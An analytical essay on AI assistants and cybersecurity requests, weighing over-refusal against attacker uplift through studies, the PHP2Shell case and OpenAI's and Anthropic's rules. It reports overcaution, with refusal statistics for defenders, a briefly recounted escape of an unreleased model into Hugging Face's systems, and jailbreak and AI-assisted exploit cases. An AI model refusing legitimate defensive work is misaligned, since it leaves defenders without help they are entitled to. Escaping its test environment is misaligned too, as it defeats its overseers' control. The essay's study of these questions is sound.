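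Bono also planted errors in the AI's verdicts. When the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 percent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email too, compared with 17 percent of those working alone. When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups did about equally well. People apparently check an AI's warnings more carefully than its reassurances. If that also holds for advisories, defenders most need to double-check the answer "your version is not affected."

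### The Defensive Refusal Bias study

The most detailed evidence about refusals comes from the company Scale AI. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so in principle every refusal was a mistake. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024.

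| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Attack vocabulary here means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". These words alone don't seem to trigger refusals. A program given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization predicted refusals barely better than chance. One that used a numerical representation of the whole text did much better, so refusals probably depended on what a request was about.

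Students who said they were on the defending team, or that the competition was official, were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for everyone else. The rate was 50 percent for requests that contained both such a statement and attack vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues then had a model rewrite requests to remove the statement, and the rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, which often include false ones. A model has good reason to give such a claim little weight, since an attacker can make it too, but it is harder to see why honest users should be refused more often for making it.

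Campbell (2026) writes in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that describing an attack in progress seemed to help a little, but he gives no figure.

### Problems with the study

The team identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. Some of these, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", can easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a check of 200 answers, the search counted 50 percent as refusals and human readers counted 35 percent. Given the reported 80 percent agreement between the two, the search wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals.

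The paper describes these 200 answers as a random sample, but that is hard to reconcile with a search that flagged only 12.2 percent of all answers. If the team drew half the sample from flagged answers, false alarms and misses would roughly cancel out in the overall rate, because there were about seven times as many unflagged answers in which to miss something. They might not cancel out in the comparisons, because false alarms probably cluster in answers about malware and exploits, which would exaggerate the effect of attack vocabulary. The paper's definition of a refusal also includes vague answers and polite deflections, so Campbell's summary is wrong to call the 12.2 percent "outright" refusals.

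The team didn't match the requests with attack vocabulary to those without it, though the paper calls them "semantically equivalent". The second group is every request that contained none of the eleven words. A student who asks for help with a payload may want something quite different from a student who asks how to read a log, so treating the two requests differently could be reasonable. An appendix says the team also rewrote refused requests without the attack words, but it gives results only for rewriting the claims of authorization. Even in those results, the refusal rate could not have risen if the team rewrote only refused requests, as the paper seems to say. Models don't always answer the same request in the same way, so a few refusals might have disappeared without any rewriting.

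Some of the most striking figures rest on very few requests. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained attack vocabulary and that only about ten of those also claimed authorization, so the 50 percent refusal rate represents roughly five refusals. The paper doesn't give the size of the task categories, and the 43.8 percent refusal rate for system hardening could come from as few as 7 refusals out of 16 requests.

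In 2024, leading models fairly often refused people defending a network or gave them evasive answers, and did so more often when the subject sounded like an attack. The ranking of tasks and the size of the authorization effect are much less certain.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) partly supports the idea that models give too little weight to circumstances. It reports that whether a model refused depended almost entirely on the user's request and hardly at all on the setting, even when the setting was a hospital or a power grid. But the researchers were looking for attacks that models should have refused, so their results can't show how often today's models refuse defenders.

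### The Talos argument

In August 2026 David J. Bianco of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, argued that model refusals impose a "safety penalty" on defenders. When a model refuses to untangle malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack. Attackers avoid this penalty because they can use openly available models that rarely refuse, or remove the safety training from others.

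Bianco's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused, and the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from China. The switch delayed the response. Bianco adds that most organizations could not have switched so quickly, because few of them run models themselves.

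He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and arrange a fallback. They could run a model on their own machines, rent capacity from a provider that adds no filters, or automatically send refused requests to a second model. He also suggests that a whole industry could share a fallback.

The argument is plausible, but it includes no refusal rates, and one part of it weakens the rest. Bianco says that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If so, a defender with a fallback ready loses only minutes to a refusal and still gets an answer of similar quality. Refusals would then seriously harm mainly the teams without a fallback, which are likely to be small.

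TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are forcing security vendors to build products on several models and to host open ones themselves. Confidentiality is another motive. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) quotes a manager at Crowdfense, a firm that searches for unknown flaws, who says his colleagues do that work on local models so that valuable findings never leave the company. Another manager complains that restrictions are driving law-abiding professionals towards Chinese models.

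The other reply is verified access, in which a company checks users and then loosens its restrictions for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer it. According to InternetUA, people in the industry complain that even verified users may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) objects that an engineer has to wait several business days and hand over an identity document for permission to protect his own service. Approval that takes days doesn't help anyone whose server is under attack now, so a team that wants verified access needs to apply before an emergency.

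### How much of this concerns reading?

Most of the evidence on refusals is about tasks that go well beyond explaining a document. System hardening means changing a system, and the one request that Campbell and colleagues print in full is for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. Log analysis is closer to reading, and the models refused none of those requests. The InternetUA article is mainly about researchers who want to reproduce a flaw to prove that it is real.

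Feng and colleagues provide a better test, although they weren't studying refusals. They only asked models to read vulnerability reports, often with a proof of concept, and rate their severity. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, refused to rate 70 of the 240 reports when the prompt contained only an instruction. When the prompt also included a worked example, it gave about six unusable answers, counting refusals. GPT-4o gave a usable answer to every report under every prompt, but Campbell and colleagues found that it refused about one in ten of the students' requests.

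The comparison is loose because the two sets of requests differ in many ways, but it suggests that a capable 2024 model rarely refused requests that only involved reading about attacks, and mainly refused some requests for help responding to them. Products in 2026 often have a separate classifier too, so this may no longer hold. The June 2026 complaint that Claude Fable 5 would not even read a blog post is about pure reading, but it is a single complaint. The engineer behind ./techtipsy wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published code against his own service, which falls somewhere between explaining an exploit and working on one.

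The evidence of benefit has a similar gap, because none of the trials or benchmarks compared administrators who read an advisory with an assistant's help to administrators who read it without that help. The trials measured how people sort emails and solve problems with accounts and devices, and the benchmarks measured models working alone.

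## What does an explanation give an attacker that the published source does not?

Many people conclude that an assistant does no harm by explaining published attack research, because attackers can read it without help and a faithful explanation contains nothing that the source doesn't. On this view, a refusal delays an attacker by a few minutes of searching and leaves a defender without an answer.

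An explanation probably gives skilled attackers little that the published source does not. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Trend Micro, itself a security company, writes that attackers often learn from security companies' blog posts how defenders work and adjust their methods. It reports that the ransomware gang Conti used to discuss such posts. Conti evidently did this without an AI assistant, since its internal messages leaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

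The argument is weaker for everyone else, because having access to a text doesn't mean being able to use it. Anyone could download the Spectre paper in 2018, but very few readers could have built an attack from it.

### Four kinds of help

An assistant can find a document, make it understandable, join it with other sources, or turn it into something that works.

Finding the material probably matters least, since any search engine can do it. It matters more when the material is obscure or scattered, as it was just before the PHP fixes came out. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online on October 20, two days before the planned release. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake, and the next morning the company Chainguard released software that already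 contained the fix, as David Pearlman (2026) recounts in *The Patch Is the Starting Gun*. An assistant with web search could have found all this for someone who had never visited the forums where it was spreading.

An explanation lets more people use the source. A reader usually needs to know how a program manages its memory to follow an exploit writeup, and an assistant can supply that background. People with some technical skill in another area probably gain the most. A complete novice may understand the explanation and still not know what to do next.

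The PHP leak also shows what people can learn by combining sources. They could tell from the numbers only that the flaws existed, and from the video that someone had exploited them, but the early release let them compare the old code with the new. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first scan for the flaws to about five hours before their official publication. The timing is consistent with the person behind the scan having pieced the leak together, but nobody has shown that they did.

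The six requests described earlier involve these kinds of help to different degrees. Any of them can include finding the document if the user doesn't supply it.

| Request | What the assistant mainly adds |
|---|---|
| 1. The gist | Understanding |
| 2. Who is affected and what to do | Understanding, and joining of version lists and vendors' notices |
| 3. How the flaw works in principle | Understanding |
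| 4. How to detect its use | Understanding and joining, and a rule that works for the defender |
| 5. A walk through the published code | Understanding of each part of the code |
| 6. Completing, adapting or running the code | Something that works for the attacker, often after joining |

The public information argument is fairly strong for the first three requests but fails for the sixth, where the assistant produces something the source did not contain. Most of the research on attack capability also concerns the sixth request.

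### From a public description to a working exploit

The best-known study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), is now dated. Fang and colleagues tested whether models could exploit 15 publicly known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of them with the CVE description and 7 percent without it. The other models and the vulnerability scanners in the comparison exploited none. The description therefore accounted for nearly all of GPT-4's success, but the other models were not capable enough to use it.

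The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for many of these flaws were already online and that the agent could search the web. If so, GPT-4 may have found some of its attacks online instead of working them out, which would be much less impressive. In CVE-Bench, a harder 2025 test with 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best agent exploited at most 13 percent.

Models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had given Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Anthropic says the model's successor, Mythos 5, does modestly better on tests of skills such as exploit development and is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

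The PHP flaws fit this trend. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one in 2024, and the security team considered a possible exploit in theory, but nobody found a way to carry it out. On August 11, 2026, Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause, and Calif had shown that it let an outsider run code. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports second-hand that researchers at Wiz credited leading AI models with making it much easier to turn the old bug into a working exploit. The comparison is imperfect because the developers had more pressing problems in 2024 and the 2026 teams included experts looking for exactly this kind of flaw.

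These results are a strong reason for caution about the sixth request, but they have little bearing on the others. If anything, they suggest that explanations are becoming less valuable to attackers, because someone with access to a model that will write the exploit doesn't need to understand the flaw.

### Malware from a blog post

Trend Micro tested more directly how much a published text helps a criminal who has an AI model. Its researchers tried to use Claude Opus 4 to recreate similar capabilities from their own published analysis of the hacking group Earth Alux's spying tools. ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* describes the result as "partial malicious code", while Assured (2025) calls it a convincing reproduction that could have become a workable threat after a little human refinement.

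Robert McArdle, who directs this kind of research at Trend Micro, told Assured that detailed papers are "effectively a specification for what the malware does". He said that more detailed writeups make the work easier, though a person still has to do some of it.

The people who ran the experiment worked for the company that had analysed the malware, so they knew what a correct result should look like. A novice might not have noticed which parts were wrong or missing. The result also doesn't show how much of the model's output came from the blog post and how much from its general knowledge of programming. Finding out would require asking the same model for the same tools without giving it the post. There is also some confusion about the models, because heise online's *Vibe malware* reports that the researchers used unrestricted ones, and Claude is not unrestricted.

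The study describes a risk that has little to do with uplift in the usual sense. A criminal who imitates the published habits of a known group can make investigators blame that group. Even a mediocre copy might be useful for this, because resembling the original matters more than working well.

McArdle nevertheless concluded that the benefits of sharing research "far outweigh the risks", according to Technology Magazine's *Trend Micro*. He wants security companies to test how AI models might interpret a report. Trend Micro publishes many such reports and has an interest in continuing, but his conclusion seems reasonable for reports that mainly help defenders recognize an attack.

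### A trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give people a task with and without an assistant. Meta did this for its 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* with 62 employees, half experienced in attacking systems and half novices. They first attempted a hacking exercise with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

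Everyone used the model in the second round, so practice should have made it look more helpful than it was, yet there was still no clear effect. But 62 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the model is very weak by today's standards. The exercises also didn't test explanations of published research. A trial that did would give every novice the same writeup and let half of them question an assistant that would explain it but not write attack code.

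### What real attackers have used models for

The most detailed recent case concerns PHP2Shell itself. The Israeli security company Dream recovered files from an attacker it believes is Chinese. According to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), the attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 targets and broke into 24, mostly on October 23 and 24. The flaws had been public for two or three days by then. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) gives the number of break-ins as 25.

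Dream found traces of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It thinks the style of nearly 40 scripts also points to AI help. The traces show which tools the attacker had, but not how much the models contributed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment on Dream's report. The exploit followed the same basic idea as the public ones, but it wasn't a copy of any of them, and the attacker had built it for one vendor's firewalls. The attacker probably got the idea from public sources and then had to do a lot of engineering, and is very unlikely to have needed an explanation of the flaw.

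Earlier reports from AI companies describe a similar mixture. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. The model did most of the work, largely with standard open-source tools, and only a few break-ins succeeded. In January 2025 Google reported that state-backed groups had used its Gemini models for many tasks, including researching publicly known flaws, and had become more productive without gaining new abilities.

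The clearest example of an attacker who wanted an explanation comes from February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI reported that a North Korean group had used language models to understand publicly reported vulnerabilities, including a well-known one in a Microsoft support tool. That flaw had been public since 2022, and Microsoft had long since fixed it. The group could have read dozens of articles about it, so the explanation probably helped only a little.

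AI companies can report only the misuse they notice on their own services, so they miss what people do with open models on their own machines. Much of the misuse they report has little to do with reading research. ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'* summarizes a 2025 Anthropic report in which attackers used Anthropic's tools to identify victims, analyse stolen data and create ransomware.

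### Measuring uplift against what is already available

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity includes a measure of uplift called capability gain, scored from 0 to 4. The baseline for this measure can include scanners and public exploit frameworks. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker then needs the expertise to sort good results from bad. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain counts as merely informational, however broad or easy it is.

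The capability gain score depends on the date, so Anthropic gives the discovery of Log4Shell a zero today but not in December 2021. The same applies to explanations. On the day of the PHP fixes, the PHP Foundation published a short account of the kind of mistake behind each flaw. An assistant that restated this account in simpler words that evening gave an expert nothing new, but the identical answer a day earlier, worked out from the leaked fragments, would have given an attacker a head start.

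However, the measure covers only whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices", and explanations mostly help people who aren't experts. An answer could score zero and still let a moderately skilled person follow a writeup they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic has good reasons to worry most about experts, who can do the most damage with extra help, but a low score isn't evidence that an explanation helps no attacker.

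In June 2026 Anthropic applied the same idea to a real dispute, after Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

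Anthropic ran this comparison itself while the US government was restricting its product, so it had a strong interest in the result. But dozens of security experts also wrote in an open letter that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

### When every company points to the others

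Five of the eight models in that comparison were Anthropic's. If a company may count its earlier products as part of what attackers already have, each release makes the next one look harmless. Companies can also count their competitors' models, as OpenAI could with Claude or Anthropic with GPT. The baseline then keeps rising even though nobody decided that the higher level was safe.

In this case the objection doesn't change the result, because the two OpenAI models and Kimi could produce the demonstration too. Kimi is also an open model, so its developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it. Refusing a request that an open model will fulfill stops only people who can't or won't use that model.

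The baseline can rise for two reasons. The Log4Shell score fell to zero because knowledge of the flaw had spread to defenders, whose scanners now find it. In the eight-model comparison, the score was low because the ability to write the demonstration had spread, and attackers can use that ability too. Only the first change makes anyone safer, so a company that says "others can do this too" should also say whether the affected systems have been fixed.

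Anthropic said the Amazon researchers' technique gave an attacker nothing new, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

### Small pieces of help that add up

Another objection is that measuring one answer at a time can miss the combined help an attacker gets from many. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise the severity of a jailbreak that becomes materially worse in combination with others. Ordinary explanations are harder to add up, because each may come from a different conversation or even a different company's assistant. If AI did help write the roughly 40 scripts that Dream found, many of them may have looked like routine programming on their own.

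Even brief summaries of advisories can help an attacker when there are many of them. If attackers can use only a few of the flaws that become public, as Mosk suggests, a model that summarized every new advisory and ranked the flaws by how easy they were to exploit would help them choose faster. The ranked list might provide measurable uplift even though no single summary would.

Attackers can use an assistant to summarize advisories in bulk. This is a real weakness of the public information argument, but it gives the assistant little reason to refuse individual summaries. Refusing would cost attackers almost nothing, because a small open model can summarize advisories cheaply, but it would leave administrators without the one summary they need. The company running the assistant is better placed than the assistant to notice an account that requests thousands of summaries and then asks for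 exploits.

### The week after the PHP fixes

An explanation is probably most useful to an attacker after a flaw becomes public and before most people have installed the fix, which is also when defenders need it most. PHP2Shell is a good test of this because many organizations recorded what happened.

Some attackers acted before any research was published, so no assistant could have affected these first attempts by explaining it. The attempt that Amazon caught on October 17 came three days before even the leak. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company blocked an attack on October 21, almost three hours before the official records of the flaws appeared.

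Many PHP services were still vulnerable after publication. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) reports that on October 22 more than 41 million PHP services on the internet ran an affected version and only about 1 million ran a fixed one. Yet very few attacks worked. By October 28 GreyNoise had recorded more than 209,000 attempts and confirmed two successes against its decoys, both from the same address. On October 30, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had taken over firewalls but no WordPress sites.

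The main obstacle was engineering. Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck told Greig that many of the circulating proofs of concept were "garbage and nonfunctional". Most worked only in a laboratory, because real servers have a standard protection that makes memory flaws harder to exploit. McIntyre's team got past that protection, but he called the work "far from trivial".

During that week, therefore, an assistant's answer to the sixth request could have helped attackers a great deal, because many people had broken code and a long list of vulnerable servers but lacked the skill to repair the code. An answer to the third request would have helped far less, since the maintainers had already explained the flaws in principle and that hadn't been enough to make the attacks work. The fifth request is the difficult one, because an assistant that walks through a broken exploit may easily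 point out why it fails, which is what many attackers wanted to know then.

Defenders, meanwhile, faced a lot of confusing information. Pearlman writes that the early leaks gave the severity as 10.0, when the actual score was 9.2. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack, then retracted the report. Cross writes that updating WordPress did not fix the flaw, because the problem was in PHP itself. Someone who ran a small WordPress site could easily have installed the wrong update and felt safe. An assistant could have prevented this by answering the second request.

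An assistant that refused to discuss wp2shell, a serious WordPress flaw, for even one day after its disclosure would have kept its explanation from administrators while attackers were already sharing tools. Searchlight Cyber disclosed the flaw in July 2026. According to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026), proof-of-concept tools appeared on GitHub within hours, and a full account of the flaw followed only after they had begun to circulate.

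People still disagree about how dangerous PHP2Shell was. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the lack of mass attacks could mean that the emergency updates worked or that attackers never managed to build a reliable exploit.

Defenders can also still need help after the first fix is released. On November 19, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new set of PHP updates, one of which completed the original PHP2Shell fix. An assistant that still recommended the October versions after that date would have left a server exposed while telling its administrator it was safe.

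## What do the AI companies' written rules allow?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules would have allowed an assistant to answer most questions about PHP2Shell, even in the week the fixes came out. An administrator could have asked what the flaws were, which versions had them, how they worked in principle and how to spot an attack. Both companies try to keep ordinary users from getting a finished exploit. Their rules are least clear about requests between these two kinds, such as explaining published code step by step.

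OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out what customers may do with Claude. In July 2026, Anthropic also published a list of which requests Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers should and shouldn't block. Customers can generally do anything a usage policy doesn't forbid, but a model with no rule for a request must base its answer on the nearest rule it has.

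### OpenAI's rule on dangerous information

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users and companies that build products on OpenAI's models can't switch off rules at the highest level, called "root". All the rules discussed here are root rules.

OpenAI's main relevant rule is that the model should not give detailed, actionable steps for anything that is illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights" that could increase the risk. In OpenAI's example, the model may describe methamphetamine, name its chemical components and explain the dangers and the law, but it may not give quantities, temperatures or durations.

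For a software flaw, this allows almost exactly the third of the six requests, an explanation of how the flaw works in principle. "Strategic insights" are harder to define. For example, knowing that a standard protection stopped most of the public exploits would help an administrator judge how urgent the PHP update was, but it would also show an attacker what the exploits still lacked.

The rule has no exception for informational or historical purposes, so a good reason for asking doesn't change it. But if users reveal that they want to do something illicit, the model should refuse even information that it would give to anyone else. In OpenAI's example, the model should not calculate the volume of a sphere for a user who is building a spherical bomb. By the same logic, if someone pastes in an advisory and mentions wanting to break into a neighbour's router, the model should not even say whether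 the router's version is affected.

If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should normally assume the best and help. It should never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse, though a human expert might well ask. Attackers would lie, so the question would mostly inconvenience honest people.

A refusal can also be partial. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the Spec's refusal style in September 2025 to "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever part of an answer is safe. Someone who asks for a working exploit could still get an explanation of the flaw and the fix.

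It is unclear how strictly a model should apply all this to computer security. The three examples under the rule concern the legal status of the Ebola virus, growing more of a dangerous pathogen, and building a bomb. None of these dangers can be fixed with anything like a software patch, so a model that learned caution from these examples might be too strict about software flaws. OpenAI says that it is still looking for the right balance on dual-use information and that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

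The wording above dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. Its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to these rules. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision that reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the same red lines. The rules on dangerous information are therefore probably the same in substance, though individual sentences may have changed.

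OpenAI also sets rules for its customers in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20. People who break these rules or get around the safeguards can lose access. The Spec leaves many harms to these policies because those harms depend on what someone later does with an answer, which isn't visible to the model.

### Anthropic's policy and its four classes

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from looking for or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's permission, gaining unauthorized access, bypassing security controls, or creating or distributing malware. It exempts lawful security research, testing and tool development on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, including work within the scope of a bug bounty program, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws.

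Nearly all of this concerns what people do to computers. Someone who asks Claude to explain a published article isn't doing anything to anyone's system, so neither the bans nor the exemption clearly applies. The policy has no specific rule about explaining published attacks. The ban on creating malware is most likely to matter to a reader, because it covers a kind of output and not just actions against a target.

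The July 2026 list is more specific. It sorts cyber requests into four classes:

- **Prohibited use** offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. It includes ransomware, stealing data, hiding an attack from security software, and developing, modifying or debugging malware.
- **High-risk dual use** is everyday work for security professionals that looks the same as an attack, such as penetration testing and exploit development.
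- **Low-risk dual use** leans towards defence. It includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- **Benign use** includes news and high-level descriptions of attacks, patching, log analysis, threat hunting, malware reverse engineering (taking malicious software apart to see what it does), education, and questions about historical vulnerabilities.

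Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the first two classes and allow the last one. It expects many low-risk requests to get through, though it still blocks a large share of them out of caution. It says legitimate high-risk requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorization. It plans to keep blocking high-risk requests until it can better limit them to people it knows to be trustworthy.

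Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits partly because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a patch. It still allows a good deal of work on finding and fixing flaws, and it does not make the public descriptions themselves off limits.

The policy and the list can conflict. Suppose an administrator wants to adapt a published exploit to check that a patch works on her own server. The *Usage Policy* allows this, but her request counts as exploit development, so the classifiers should block it. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, saying that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has violated the policy. Whether this block is a false refusal depends on which document one takes as the company's rules.

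### The six requests compared

The table shows how the October 2025 Model Spec and Anthropic's four classes apply to the six requests. The OpenAI column needs more interpretation because the Spec's rule on dangerous information is general, while Anthropic's list is specific to security.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The gist | Allowed as neutral fact | Benign, as news or a high-level description |
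| 2. Who is affected and what to do | Allowed as neutral fact | Benign, as patch management |
| 3. How the flaw works in principle | Allowed without step-by-step instructions | Benign if the answer is high-level or the flaw is "historical" |
| 4. How to detect its use | Probably allowed | Benign, as threat hunting or log analysis |
| 5. A walk through the published code | Unclear, and depends partly on whether the user pasted the code | Benign for malware, unclear for exploits |
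| 6. Completing, adapting or running the code | Not allowed if the result is a set of usable steps for causing harm | High-risk dual use, or prohibited if the code is malware |

The first two rows are easy cases. OpenAI has also committed to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information", which could reasonably include which version of PHP to install. Refusing to summarize an ordinary advisory would be a mistake under either company's rules.

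In the fourth row, a precise detection rule could in theory conflict with OpenAI's ban on strategic insights. I would be surprised if OpenAI meant to ban such rules, since they describe the traces an attack leaves, not the steps for carrying it out.

The sixth row has an exception for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in August 2026 the company opened two tiers of access that let them get from a security finding to a tested fix in authorized work. It isn't obvious how this fits with root rules, which nobody can switch off. Presumably OpenAI thinks that authorized testing is neither illicit nor harmful, so the rule doesn't cover it. But then the rule doesn't cover an unapproved administrator testing her own server either, and the real problem is that the model can't tell who she is.

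In the fifth row, Anthropic calls the reverse engineering of malware benign, even though malware is built to do harm and many proofs of concept aren't. This is probably because attackers already have the malware and defenders need to understand it. The same is true of a published exploit, so one could argue that explaining it should be benign too. However, a published exploit may be deliberately incomplete, and a careful explanation could show a reader what is missing, whereas malware found on a victim's computer usually works already.

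### The transformation exception

OpenAI makes one exception to its rule on dangerous information. The model may transform or analyse material that the user supplied directly, even if it would not be allowed to produce the same content from scratch. The listed tasks are translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar.

Under the exception, the answer should contain only material from the user's own text, without new forbidden content or more refined versions of dangerous details. The model should not create or infer missing parts, and should not "clarify or correct" instructions intended for harmful or illicit activities. It may not use a link or title to fetch forbidden content. The exception covers only information, so the model can't justify running an attack as a translation of the user's code.

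Most requests about published attack research don't need the exception, because a summary without dangerous steps is allowed anyway. The exception matters when the document contains working instructions and a faithful answer would repeat some of them.

OpenAI argues that someone who already has a text gains very little from a transformed version, particularly since many simpler tools can translate, format or spell-check it. Transforming text also has many legitimate uses, such as content moderation. The exception is easy to check because nobody has to guess who the user was or what they wanted.

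These arguments work well for translation and formatting but less well for explanation, because a spell-checker can't make a dense exploit writeup understandable to a newcomer. OpenAI's examples of what other tools can do leave out summarizing and paraphrasing, although the exception covers both. The two examples of the exception itself don't help much either. In one, the user wants a question about cannabis translated into German, and in the other, the user wants a list of former students turned into a spreadsheet.

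"Explaining" isn't one of the listed tasks. It might count as analysis, which the rule allows, or as clarification, which it forbids for harmful instructions. Much depends on what "intended" means. A researcher who publishes a proof of concept usually intends to show that a flaw is real, so clarifying it might be allowed. A ransomware gang intends its script to cause harm, so explaining it might be forbidden even when the victim's security team asks, which can't be what OpenAI wants. The rule would make more sense if it depended on what the explanation enables a reader to do, rather than on what the code's author intended.

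An explanation also needs information that isn't in the document. Strictly speaking, the exception doesn't allow this, but ordinary background knowledge doesn't need an exception. The model may explain how memory works because it could do so in any conversation, and it may paraphrase the exploit because the user supplied it. But the two together can provide uplift, even though each is allowed and neither counts as added detail.

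Errors in a document also make it harder to explain safely. Suppose a user pastes in one of the many broken PHP exploits and asks what each part does. If the model points out why the code fails, it helps fix an attack, but staying silent leaves a gap in an explanation the user will probably take as complete. Under OpenAI's rule, staying silent seems to be the better choice. The model could at least tell the user that it is explaining what the code is supposed to do, not whether it works. This restriction shouldn't extend to the defensive parts of a document. If a pasted advisory gives the wrong version number for the fix, the assistant should correct it.

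The exception has some loopholes too. Users can paste in several documents and ask for a combined summary, which uses only material they supplied. But joining scattered sources is one way an assistant can help an attacker, as the leak before the PHP fixes showed. Pasting a text also doesn't prove that anyone else has it. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the right to share what they provide, so the exception would cover a stolen, unpublished exploit as well as a published article.

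### Pasted, linked or remembered

The exception fits pasted text best, because the argument for it depends on the user already having the material. Uploaded files should also count, since OpenAI's example uses a PDF list of former students.

A link to a public page is a harder case. A user who has the address can normally paste the page's text into the conversation, so the restriction delays an attacker by a few seconds. It probably does more to confuse honest users, who may not understand why the assistant will paraphrase a pasted passage but not the same passage behind a link. Some caution is still reasonable, because the user may never have opened the page, or may not have been able to, and the page may lead the assistant to further material that the user doesn't know about.

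The restriction makes more sense when the user gives only a title or a vague description. Someone who asks for "that article about the firewall exploit" may not have found it, and an assistant that tracks it down does research an attacker would otherwise have to do. The case for an exception is weakest when the model answers from memory, because there is no document to check the answer against and the model may blend sources or invent details.

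These rules should not stop an assistant from looking up an advisory. OpenAI's restriction applies only to fetching content that the model would not be allowed to produce itself, and the model is allowed to produce a list of affected versions. An assistant can also follow a link to an exploit writeup and summarize it, as long as it leaves out the usable steps.

### A case where the answers differ

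A student preparing for a security certificate wants to understand Log4Shell, the 2021 logging flaw. She names a well-known writeup and asks the assistant to explain the published attack step by step.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the model should explain to her how the flaw works but leave out any steps detailed enough to follow. The transformation exception doesn't apply because she named the writeup but didn't paste it, and there is no exception for education or history. If she later pastes the text, the model may paraphrase those steps.

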